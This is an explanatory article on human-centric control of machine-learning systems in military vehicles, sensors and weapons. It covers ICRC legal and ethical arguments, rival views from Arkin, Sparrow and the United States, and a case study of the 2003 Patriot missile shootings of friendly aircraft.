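# Human-centric control of machine-learning systems in military vehicles, sensors and weapons

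## From sensor reading to action, and where people take part

Armed forces use software to drive vehicles, search sensor images and find or attack targets, and a growing share of that software uses machine learning. Engineers fit a machine-learning system's behaviour to example data, whereas a rule-based system follows conditions its programmers wrote. Human-centric control means designing, limiting and operating machine-learning systems so that people can foresee, direct and stop what they do. It starts from the needs of the people who must make decisions and the effects on the people exposed to the system.

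Many weapons in service are rule-based. For example, the software of a ship's air-defence gun might contain a rule to open fire if an object approaches faster than a set speed on a course that meets the ship. An engineer can read the rule, test values on either side of it and predict the result. A learned system has no such rule to read, because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that protects victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict. According to its position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), learned systems are much harder to predict than pre-programmed ones, and even their developers can find it difficult to tell what a system has learned.

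### One vehicle, step by step

This section uses the example of a hypothetical tracked ground vehicle with a camera, a learned detector and a heavy machine gun, whose operator sits at a screen some kilometres behind it. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* describes a similar vehicle, the DevDroid TW 12.7, which is small and tracked and carries a .50-calibre gun. A soldier can control it from up to 15 miles away, while its software helps it cross rough ground. The detector has a precedent in ATLAS, a prototype that the US Army showed to reporters in October 2020. A vehicle that combined the two would work as follows.

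The camera measures light or heat and turns it into a grid of numbers. An infrared frame of 640 by 512 pixels contains 327,680 numbers, one for the heat arriving at each spot. Anything the camera does not detect, such as a person behind a wall, is missing from every later step.

The detection software then searches the grid for regions that resemble its training examples and draws a box around each. Classification attaches a label and a score to each box, such as "truck, 0.83", though many detectors do both steps in one pass. Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a truck passing behind a tree counts as the same truck when it reappears. When two vehicles cross paths, a tracking error can transfer a correct label to the wrong vehicle.

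The output then becomes a recommendation to a person or a command to a machine. In ATLAS it was mostly a recommendation. According to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020), a rotating infrared sensor fed the learned detector, and pictures of the supposed threats lined up on the left of a touchscreen. When the operator touched one, the gun swung onto it and the system proposed ammunition and a firing mode. The operator could accept the proposal and pull the trigger, change the settings or break off, and the whole process could take seconds.

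In an Abrams tank, people do nearly all of that work. The commander scans for threats and picks one. The gunner aims the sight at it, chooses the weapon, enters the ammunition type, measures the range with a laser and fires. ATLAS took over the search and selected what to show the crew. The crew still chose among the pictures, checked the system's proposal and pulled the trigger.

### What the score means

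Engineers train a classifier by showing it labeled images and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels more often. Ukraine now supplies labeled battlefield video to arms makers on a large scale. The clips are labeled by target and conditions and include tanks in winter, trucks at night and thermal footage, according to Tiền Phong's *Ukraine mở kho hơn 5 triệu video chiến trường*, whose title refers to more than five million battlefield videos.

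Given a new image, the network multiplies and adds the pixel values through many layers and ends with one raw number per class. Suppose the classes are tank, truck, person and background, and one box yields 4, 2, 1 and 0. A common last step, the softmax function, turns these into shares of one:

p(class i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here z stands for the raw numbers. The tank's share is 54.6 divided by 65.7, or 0.83. The truck gets 0.11, the person 0.04 and the background 0.02. If the camera is pointed at a combine harvester, for which this classifier has no class, the four shares still add up to one, and "tank" may well score highest. The score ranks only the available labels. It equals the chance of being right only if boxes that score 0.83 for "tank" are tanks 83 per cent of the time. Engineers call that match calibration, and it can fail when conditions in the field differ from the training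 data, a problem known as distribution shift.

Someone also has to choose the score above which a box appears on the screen. Raising this threshold reduces false positives, where the software reports a target that is not there, but increases false negatives, where it misses a real one. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting of civilian robotics experts, illustrates the trade-off with self-driving cars. Some braked hard for hazards that did not exist; in 2018 one failed to identify a pedestrian crossing the road, did not brake and killed her. Developers who use the Ukrainian footage measure both kinds of error, and a manager at one company reported a false-identification rate below 5 per cent. That figure comes from training results and does not measure how many targets the model missed or how it would perform on a front it had no footage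 of.

Even a correct label falls short of knowledge. The ICRC report uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between matching numbers and grasping what a thing is. A classifier trained on pictures of cats on chairs may find cats only on chairs, or label an empty chair a cat. The Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman makes much the same point about drones in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*: the software compares camera images with examples loaded earlier and does not understand the situation as an operator does. (Strictly, a trained network keeps weights fitted to the examples and not the pictures themselves, but his conclusion holds either way.)

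The gap matters most when the software labels an object correctly but the object is not a lawful target. A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) sat at the ATLAS screen and found that the software had marked as valid targets a real pick-up truck and dummies representing enemy infantry and vehicles. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, allows an attack on a pick-up carrying a gun crew but forbids one on a pick-up carrying a family, and the two may look the same in an infrared outline.

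### Steering, sensing and attacking

The same methods serve three different jobs, and a mistake costs something different in each.

Software that steers a vehicle can drive it into a ditch or a person. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* reports that a Ukrainian ground robot covered nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional model of it, and the robot used cameras and sensors to recognise terrain and obstacles. Ukrainian ground robots cost roughly $1,000 to $64,000 each, so losing one with a load of ammunition to a wrong turn is bearable. The same error is much more serious with a wounded soldier on board, and the report singles out medical evacuation as one of the uses for this technology.

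Software that points a sensor or reads its images can miss something or raise a false alarm. Neither error harms anyone immediately, but a missed gun position may later kill soldiers, and a false entry on a map may reach a targeting officer who does not know where it came from. Such software is often a decision-support system, which analyses data and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person.

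When software selects or attacks a target, an error can kill someone. The ICRC currently defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The weapon matches sensor input against a target profile, a set of characteristics such as the shape, speed, or infrared or radar signature of a military vehicle. Software that only navigates or watches does not make a weapon autonomous under this definition, however advanced it is.

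A weapon also does not need machine learning to count as autonomous. The ICRC's 2019 report cites a survey that found 49 existing autonomous weapon systems, and says that such weapons generally ran on simple rules. The survey counted 50 more systems that recognised targets automatically but left the attack to an operator. The two kinds of system can differ only in their software. On the example vehicle, a software update that connects the detector's output to the trigger would turn a remotely operated gun into an autonomous weapon without changing the camera, gun or tracks.

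### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels describe a person's place in this chain. With a human in the loop, each action needs a person's approval. A human on the loop can only supervise the action and stop it, and a human out of the loop can do neither. Outlook India (2026) notes that these labels are not universally agreed legal classes, and that the actual degree of control depends on the design, the deployment and the chance to intervene.

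The operator of the gun vehicle is "in the loop" if they approve every shot, however much time and information they have. But their approval adds very little when they have only four seconds, a small still picture and a box marked "vehicle", rather than ten minutes, live video and a map of friendly patrols and inhabited houses.

An operator can also approve or refuse only what appears on the screen. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator") quotes a delighted Ukrainian soldier as saying that you may not see the target at all, while the AI spots it from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square. This is a military advantage, but the person who confirms the target may have no evidence except the square. People already tend to accept a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias.

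The gun could instead fire by itself unless the operator stops it, but only at armoured vehicles, on 200 metres of closed road, for one hour, and after a patrol has checked that no civilians remain. The operator would then be on the loop and approve nothing, but the commander could foresee what the gun would hit rather better than Tuesday's operator could. If a tank crew climbed out to surrender, someone would still have to notice in time to stop the gun.

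When the radio link fails, a gun that needs approval for each shot stops firing, but one that needs only the absence of a veto keeps firing with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers made it shut down on losing contact. Jamming may therefore remove all human control from the veto arrangement, even though it seems only slightly looser than requiring approval.

The labels also apply to individual functions rather than whole vehicles. Roboticists call it direct control when a person operates every function, supervisory control when the machine performs a task while a person watches, and shared control when the person and machine divide the functions between them. A vehicle that drives itself over rough ground while a soldier aims and fires the gun is under shared control, and "autonomous" or "remote-controlled" would each describe only some of its functions.

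### Where people exercise control

People can control a system at three stages. Engineers usually do so during design and testing, commanders when they set limits before use, and operators during operation.

Engineers choose the classes, the training images, the threshold, what the screen shows and how the system responds to a lost link. Users can take part at this stage. By the time of the demonstration, 44 soldiers had tried ATLAS, and the Army was collecting their views on the interface while changes were still easy to make. Testers then have to find out how the system behaves in the conditions it will meet, including those an enemy creates to fool it.

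Limits set before use matter most for autonomous weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, explains that the environment triggers such a weapon, so the user does not know the specific target, time or place of the attack. The limits therefore have to provide some of the control that a user has when aiming an ordinary gun. The report proposes restrictions on the weapon itself (types of target, duration, area, effects, a way to deactivate it) and on its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out for the length of the operation. The closed road in the example uses both. The report also proposes designing the interaction between person and machine so that a user can supervise and intervene where necessary.

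According to the ICRC's 2019 report, intervening during operation requires continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working means of stepping in, such as a permanent communication link. The ICRC adds that even these do not guarantee control, and that a sudden stop can sometimes do more harm than waiting.

There are strong arguments for less human involvement at this last point. The first is speed. The ATLAS project's slogan was "time is a weapon", and the Army promised in a video that crews would complete three engagements in the time of one. According to Breaking Defense, the side that sees the other and fires first usually survives a tank battle. The second is that remote control depends on a communications link. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes remote operators using armed aerial and ground vehicles to kill a five-man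 Russian squad, an operation that relied on satellite internet. If Russia finds a cheap way to block the service, full autonomy becomes the obvious remedy, although even the best machine vision still fails on churned-up ground. The third is that a robot at the front takes a soldier's place there. The ICRC's response to the argument about speed is that systems may need to inform decisions at "human speed", which an army that expects its opponent to fire first will find hard to accept.

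Careful work at one point does not make up for neglect at another. An operator can press a stop button only if engineers have built one. However well engineers have tested a detector, a commander or an operator still has to account for refugees who began using the road that morning.

### Two senses of "human-centric"

Engineers often call a system human-centric when they build it around its user. ATLAS was human-centric in this sense. Soldiers tried the screen, the Army considered their feedback, and one touch replaced a series of switches that a gunner has to work by feel. The ICRC uses the term more broadly. Its approach starts, for legal and moral reasons, with the obligations of the people who decide, and aims to protect the people whom the decision affects.

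The same features often serve both aims. Live video, a map of inhabited houses and a few more seconds help both the gunner and the family in the pick-up. But a gunner may prefer the fastest possible screen, and a compulsory second look before firing would feel like a nuisance whenever the first look was right. Designers will hear that complaint in feedback sessions with soldiers. The family does not attend those sessions, so someone else has to put its interests into the requirements.

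## The Red Cross argument for a human-centred approach

Since 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued for what it calls a human-centred approach to military AI. It argues that users cannot foresee the effects of a weapon that uses machine learning well enough, that the law of armed conflict requires judgments only people can make, and that a person must bear moral responsibility for a decision to use force. Roboticists, governments and philosophers have disputed all three claims, and only part of the argument applies to unarmed vehicles and sensors.

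The ICRC does not oppose new military technology as such. It accepts that more precise weapons can spare civilians and that software that analyses information faster may help commanders obey the law. But it insists that military uses of AI are choices that states make, and that AI should help human decision-makers without replacing them.

### From questions to proposed rules

The 2019 position paper covers any military hardware that AI might control: aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels, armed or unarmed. The software may run the whole machine or a single function such as navigation, surveillance or targeting. Autonomous weapons worry the ICRC most. Unarmed systems raise questions about safety and how people and machines work together, and the ICRC suggests the civilian debate about self-driving cars may offer lessons.

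The ICRC put three groups of questions to governments about autonomous weapons. Applied to the tracked gun vehicle described earlier, the first group covers how closely a person must watch the gun while it operates, and whether they must be able to step in and switch it off. The second covers how well people can predict what the gun will do and with what consequences, and how likely it is to fail. Reliability alone is not enough, because a gun can reliably fire at every warm, upright shape without being able to tell a soldier from a farmer. The third covers operating limits: what task the gun may perform, whether it may fire at people or only at equipment, whether it may enter a populated area, how long it may run by itself and how far it may travel.

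In the 2021 edition, the ICRC replaces these questions with the controls it developed with SIPRI in 2020, which cover the weapon, its surroundings and the interaction between person and machine. The ICRC now places predictability alongside supervision, because users need the machine to be predictable in order to supervise it.

Two months later, in May 2021, the ICRC went further and recommended that states adopt binding rules that prohibit some autonomous weapons and strictly regulate all others, as its *Autonomous weapons* explains. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which updates a paper from October 2025, sets out its current legal position. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Any other autonomous weapon should attack only "military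 objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The ICRC also wants limits on duration, area and scale, and a person able to supervise and deactivate the weapon.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, welcomes the current draft text as a basis for negotiation. But it objects that the draft does not ban weapons that target people and, unlike earlier versions, does not restrict targets to military objectives by nature.

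### Foreseeing what a learned weapon will do

The argument from unpredictability has four steps:

1. Attackers may use only weapons that they can direct at a specific military objective and whose effects they can limit.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, so they can meet this duty only by predicting what will trigger the weapon and what will follow.
3. Learned software makes that prediction too uncertain.
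4. Weapons that select targets with learned software are therefore likely to be indiscriminate, and unlawful.

The first step of the argument is established law. The need for prediction also applies to weapons without machine learning. A landmine has a very simple trigger, and anyone can predict that it will explode under enough weight, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons for that reason. Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit, gave a more modern example in an interview in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, can correctly identify an enemy radar and dive onto it even if the radar stands on infrastructure that civilians also use.

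Machine learning adds uncertainty about what will trigger a weapon. The ICRC points out that developers find it hard to know when training is complete, and that representative data from armed conflicts is scarce. Enemies will also try to deceive the software. In one experiment, researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle, and a baseball that it labelled an espresso.

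The ICRC also states that the same learned system may respond differently to the same situation. This needs qualifying, because a typical detector with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same pixels. But no two frames of a real road contain the same pixels, and a small change in light or angle can change the answer. A weapon that goes on learning after activation is even harder to predict, because its software is no longer quite the same as the version testers examined. In its legal paper, the ICRC regards such weapons as potentially indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful however carefully a commander used them.

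An engineer may reply that people can predict a weapon without understanding its insides. Gunners do not calculate the airflow around each shell; they use tables based on test firings. If a detector mistook one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank during realistic trials, a commander would have a number to work with. Suppose the gun fires at whatever the detector calls a tank, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. With an error rate of p for each civilian vehicle, the chance of at least one wrongful strike in n encounters is

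1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01, the risk is about 5 per cent over five encounters and nearly 40 per cent over fifty. The same gun is therefore far more dangerous during a week at a crossroads than during an hour on a closed road, which is a good reason to limit where and for how long it is used, whether its software is learned or rule-based.

However, p may not stay at 0.01, because an enemy who finds out what the detector responds to can change its input. Reading the firing tables for a shell gives the enemy no such way to change how it flies. The detector's mistakes are also not independent, so if it mistakes one combine harvester for a tank, it will probably do the same with every harvester of that model in the district.

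In its 2024 report on the challenges of contemporary armed conflict, the ICRC asks for users to have a reasonable degree of certainty about a weapon's effects, which requires knowledge of its sensors, its target profile and its likely errors. The 2026 paper compares this to what a commander must know about guided bombs. The commander has to know whether a bomb steers by satellite signal or by laser, because the enemy can defeat satellite guidance with false signals and laser guidance with smoke. Similarly, a commander needs to know how a machine-learning weapon can fail, but does not need an explanation of every weight in its network.

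By that standard, the argument is strong against a weapon controlled by machine learning in a village and much weaker against one that attacks submarines in open water, where few other objects have a similar signature. The ICRC's position allows for this difference, since it holds that weapons controlled by machine learning are likely to have unpredictable effects but does not propose to ban machine learning as such.

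### Judgments that the law requires of people

International humanitarian law binds people, including those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. They must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets and take precautions to reduce the risk to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The ICRC infers that combatants cannot transfer these judgments to a machine.

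The next premise is that the judgments depend on context. The ICRC explains that a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection for as long as the act lasts. A target profile does not reveal the thief's motive. Some states regard a white flag as a sign of surrender and others as a request to negotiate. A civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while it is used that way.

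The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge the lawfulness of an autonomous weapon's strikes before they activate it. They must consider every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. This conclusion depends on the view that an attack begins at activation, on which lawyers disagree. The ICRC's practical reason is that a person has to make the judgment, and no person takes part after activation. Commanders can judge strikes in advance when the targets are tanks, whose status hardly changes, but rarely when they are people, who may surrender or be wounded within seconds.

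The United States draws a more favourable conclusion about autonomy from the same body of law. Its *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the United Nations talks, presents autonomy as a way to carry out a commander's intent and thereby the law. The reasoning, which already appears in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), is that commanders intend to comply with the law and minimise harm to civilians, so a weapon that does what they intend helps them do both.

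How well this works depends on the task. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), which reaffirms the 2019 paper, describes three uses of autonomy. It can help a weapon strike a target the commander has chosen, inform the commander's choice of target, or select targets the commander did not know of when the weapon was activated. The ICRC does not strongly object to a weapon that steers itself more accurately onto a chosen target, and its definition of an autonomous weapon excludes one that merely locks on to a target.

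Targets that the commander doesn't know about are the difficult case. A commander can intend to destroy any tank that comes down a certain road, and a weapon can carry out that intention. But if the crew of one tank has climbed out to surrender, the commander has no intention about that particular tank, because they do not know it exists. The commander's general intention to obey the law helps the crew only if someone has translated it into conditions that a sensor can detect.

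The two sides disagree about how specific a commander's judgment must be and whether new rules are needed. In a 2024 submission, the United States maintained that existing law already provides the framework of prohibitions and regulations, while the ICRC wants new rules that go beyond it. SIPRI (2021) reported that states and experts still disputed how far existing law limits autonomous weapons.

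### Could machines comply better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that future robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to shoot first to save its own life, and it does not panic, seek revenge or disregard evidence that contradicts its expectations. In support, he cited a survey of American troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

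Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a component that checks each proposed shot against written prohibitions and blocks it if one applies. The governor is rule-based, but applying its rules requires facts, such as whether a person is armed, wounded or surrendering. Today a learned detector would most likely supply those facts. If the detector labelled a surrendering man "combatant", a rule against firing on anyone labelled "surrendering" would not protect him.

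The ICRC calls it a false equivalence to compare a human decision with a machine process. A person launches the attack either way, so the proper comparison is between someone who uses an autonomous weapon and someone who uses a different weapon. Arkin could accept this correction and still claim that a commander who sends a machine may kill fewer civilians than one who sends a frightened squad, though only evidence could settle whether that is true.

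The ICRC's evidence comes from history. Its statement to the UN Security Council, *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, notes that promoters advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. It adds that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have caused widespread devastation for civilians. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, made the same point in November 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Rotes Kreuz* (2026).

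This record is a good reason to distrust sales talk, but it does not test Arkin's claim. An army with permissive targeting rules will cause devastation with any weapon, and Arkin was describing machines built for restraint. The ICRC's 2024 report does more damage to his case when it notes that armed forces are building up data to identify targets, but that it is unclear whether they invest as much in data about the people and objects they must not attack. Without such data, a detector cannot learn to recognise a surrender. Arkin later supported a moratorium on these weapons until they could meet the required standard, so he and the ICRC differ less in practice than in their arguments.

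### Who answers for a death?

The ICRC would object even if Arkin were right, because its ethical argument does not depend on how accurate the machine is. It argues that people, unlike machines, are moral agents, and that only a moral agent can make a morally responsible decision or recognise the person targeted as a human being. When a weapon selects its own target, nobody makes a decision about that particular person, so the ICRC concludes that both responsibility and recognition are missing.

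The philosopher Robert Sparrow developed the point about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. In his view, programmers who have disclosed a weapon's limits cannot fairly be blamed for choices that its design left open, and a commander cannot fairly be blamed for behaviour that they could neither predict nor control. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that this "responsibility gap" would make it unethical to use such weapons.

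The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for the decision to use the weapon. An artillery officer who carelessly shells a village is to blame even if they chose no individual victim. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) recommends procedures and doctrine that set standards of responsible use, which a state can apply under its domestic law to hold commanders and operators accountable.

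The ICRC agrees on the legal point, since it maintains that a person always decides to launch the attack and remains accountable for it. This is slightly at odds with the appeal that its president and the UN Secretary-General issued in August 2026, in which they warned that responsibility for errors and breaches would become harder to establish. Both statements can be true, because a person may be legally responsible even when investigators cannot show what that person knew about the software.

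The gun vehicle example shows how much of the gap remains. If the commander sends the vehicle down a road that nobody has checked and it kills a family, the commander was reckless and there is no gap. If the patrol checked the road and the trials were conducted honestly, and the gun still kills the family, perhaps nobody did wrong, but the same can happen with an ordinary shell. The hard case is a gun that shoots a surrendering tank crew for reasons no careful commander could have foreseen. A soldier who knowingly did that would be guilty of a war crime, but the gun has malfunctioned. A state could still decide to punish the commander, which would give the dead men's relatives someone to blame, but the punishment would not be just.

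Sparrow's responsibility gap therefore exists roughly to the extent that people cannot predict what a weapon will do. If they can foresee its behaviour, the argument from responsibility adds little to the case against it beyond a psychological warning. The ICRC's 2019 paper uses the term "moral buffer" for this risk that people may feel the system is responsible instead of them, whatever the law says.

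### Is a human killer any better for dignity?

Gisel says that autonomous weapons reduce human beings to data that sensors capture and algorithms analyse. The ICRC considers this incompatible with the dignity of the people under attack.

There are many counterexamples in war. An artillery crew fires at a map reference and a bomber crew at coordinates, and neither sees the people it kills. A sniper sees the person he kills, but may hate him. If dignity requires the killer to recognise each victim as a person, much lawful shelling also violates it. If it requires only that some person decided to use force, the commander who activated the gun has met that requirement. The ICRC's 2026 paper is a legal paper that excludes ethics, so it does not specify which of these requirements it means by dignity.

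Restraint is a better defence of the dignity argument. A person may hold fire even when the law permits the shot, and the ICRC argues that this possibility disappears when no human takes the decision. A gunner who sees a soldier washing at a stream may decide to leave him alone, but a gun that matches him to a target profile will fire. That loss is real, though its size is hard to estimate. A gunner who can show mercy can also shoot out of rage, which is the behaviour that Arkin wants to remove. Civilians might prefer machines if machines would kill fewer of them, but anyone who accepts the dignity argument in full must be prepared to keep human gunners even then.

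The ICRC considers its ethical concerns most acute where weapons target people directly. The dignity argument has some force against those weapons, but it does not apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

### Unarmed vehicles and sensors

Of the ICRC's arguments, the one from unpredictability applies most widely beyond weapons. A robot that carries ammunition can run over a child, and its users need to know how its software behaves when snow covers the track. In a paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2019) noted that industry standards for factory robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars already contain strict requirements for supervision and deactivation, for predictability and reliability, and for operating limits. The ICRC raises the same three groups of questions about weapons. For a supply robot, however, these are questions of safety engineering, and the ban on indiscriminate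 weapons does not apply.

The legal argument applies to a sensor once its output contributes to an attack. The ICRC accepts that computers may help with legal assessments. Some states already use them to estimate civilian casualties, but a person still has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive. If a learned detector on an unarmed reconnaissance vehicle labels a house as a command post, an officer planning to strike it must assess whether the label is right and the attack lawful. An officer who trusts the label without checking it is what the ICRC calls a human rubber stamp. Experiments on how people check a machine's identifications are relevant to how often this happens. When the same vehicle uses its detector only to avoid trees, the rules on attacks do not apply, although armed forces still have a general duty to take care to spare civilians.

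Sparrow's argument applies only to the use of force. If a supply robot kills a pedestrian, investigators can ask who built it, who tested it and who sent it out, much as they would after an accident with an army lorry. Nobody decided to attack the pedestrian, so investigators don't need to find someone responsible for a decision to kill.

The dignity argument does not cover steering errors either, but it may cover some sensors. The ICRC's 2019 paper foresaw systems that combine sensor readings, communications, social media and biometric data to determine whether a particular person may be attacked. The paper also calls for human control over detention decisions for similar reasons, even though detention involves no weapon. Systems that combine data in this way turn a person into data even if the surveillance cameras that feed them are unarmed and a human signs the order.

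## The Patriot missile shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that can fire automatically under its crew's supervision. Its classification software was rule-based, so the shootings are evidence about how people supervise an automatic weapon and only indirectly about machine learning.

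### From radar track to launch

When a Patriot radar detects an object, the system calculates its speed, altitude and trajectory. According to Military Times' *Patriot air defense interception is costly* (2026), the system then tries to identify the object and works out whether it is heading for a protected area. If the battery engages, a launcher fires an interceptor towards the predicted meeting point, and the radar sends it corrections in flight.

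Patriot has two operating modes: semi-automatic, with an operator in the loop, and automatic, with an operator on the loop.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers the lower sky, where traffic is far heavier and mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

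An engagement with a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to run step by step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army left the war confident in the automatic mode, although there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. At 2:48 in the morning local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet.

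The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions, were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The descending Tornado's flight profile met these criteria. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their screen, coming straight at them.

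A Patriot crew could check whether an aircraft was friendly with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Coalition aircraft used both an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

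The check was also weaker than it looked, because the software already used a missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The crew therefore learned little new when the track did not reply.

A wider view of the airspace would have given the crew independent evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. It thought a crew with the wider view would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

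According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile. They fired in accordance with their rules of engagement.

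US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found no negligence by the crew. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the planning of aircraft routes.

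### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shooting, commanders wanted another check before each launch. Batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

According to Hawley, this precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the predicted intercept point, the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

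Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different sequence. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his ship when one battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and told the command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

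The accounts differ on whether the aircraft or interference produced the track, and on whether the command post ordered a launch or only readiness. If Central Command is right, the operators gave too much weight to the second report. Two batteries with the same software, looking at the same aircraft, can easily make the same mistake, so a matching report from a second battery is weaker confirmation than one from a different kind of sensor.

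Hawley adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the other probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

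But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Suppose that N friendly flights each carry a chance f of a mistaken engagement, and that the batteries also engage all M enemy missiles. The expected share of engagements directed at friends is then roughly

fN / (fN + M)

Two mistakes in 41,000 flights put f at only about one in 20,000, but two of the eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. In a war with 200 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same f would make about one engagement in 4,000 a mistake. This model is rough, because many of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot battery, but it shows why a crew should have doubted the software over Iraq, even though trusting it would be reasonable in a mass missile attack.

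The task force found three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis air-defence ships did not share a common picture of the sky, which could leave a battery very much alone. Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The task force called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. It cautioned that it often had too little data to establish exact causes.

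### Why supervising is harder than operating

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment.

Hawley argues that automation made the operator's job harder. An operator who works by hand follows each object as it appears and knows what is around it. A supervisor may watch for hours with nothing to do, then have a minute to work out what is happening, why the software has classified a track as hostile and whether it is wrong. This also requires knowing how the software classifies tracks. The supervisor's own skills fade because the software performs most of the tasks.

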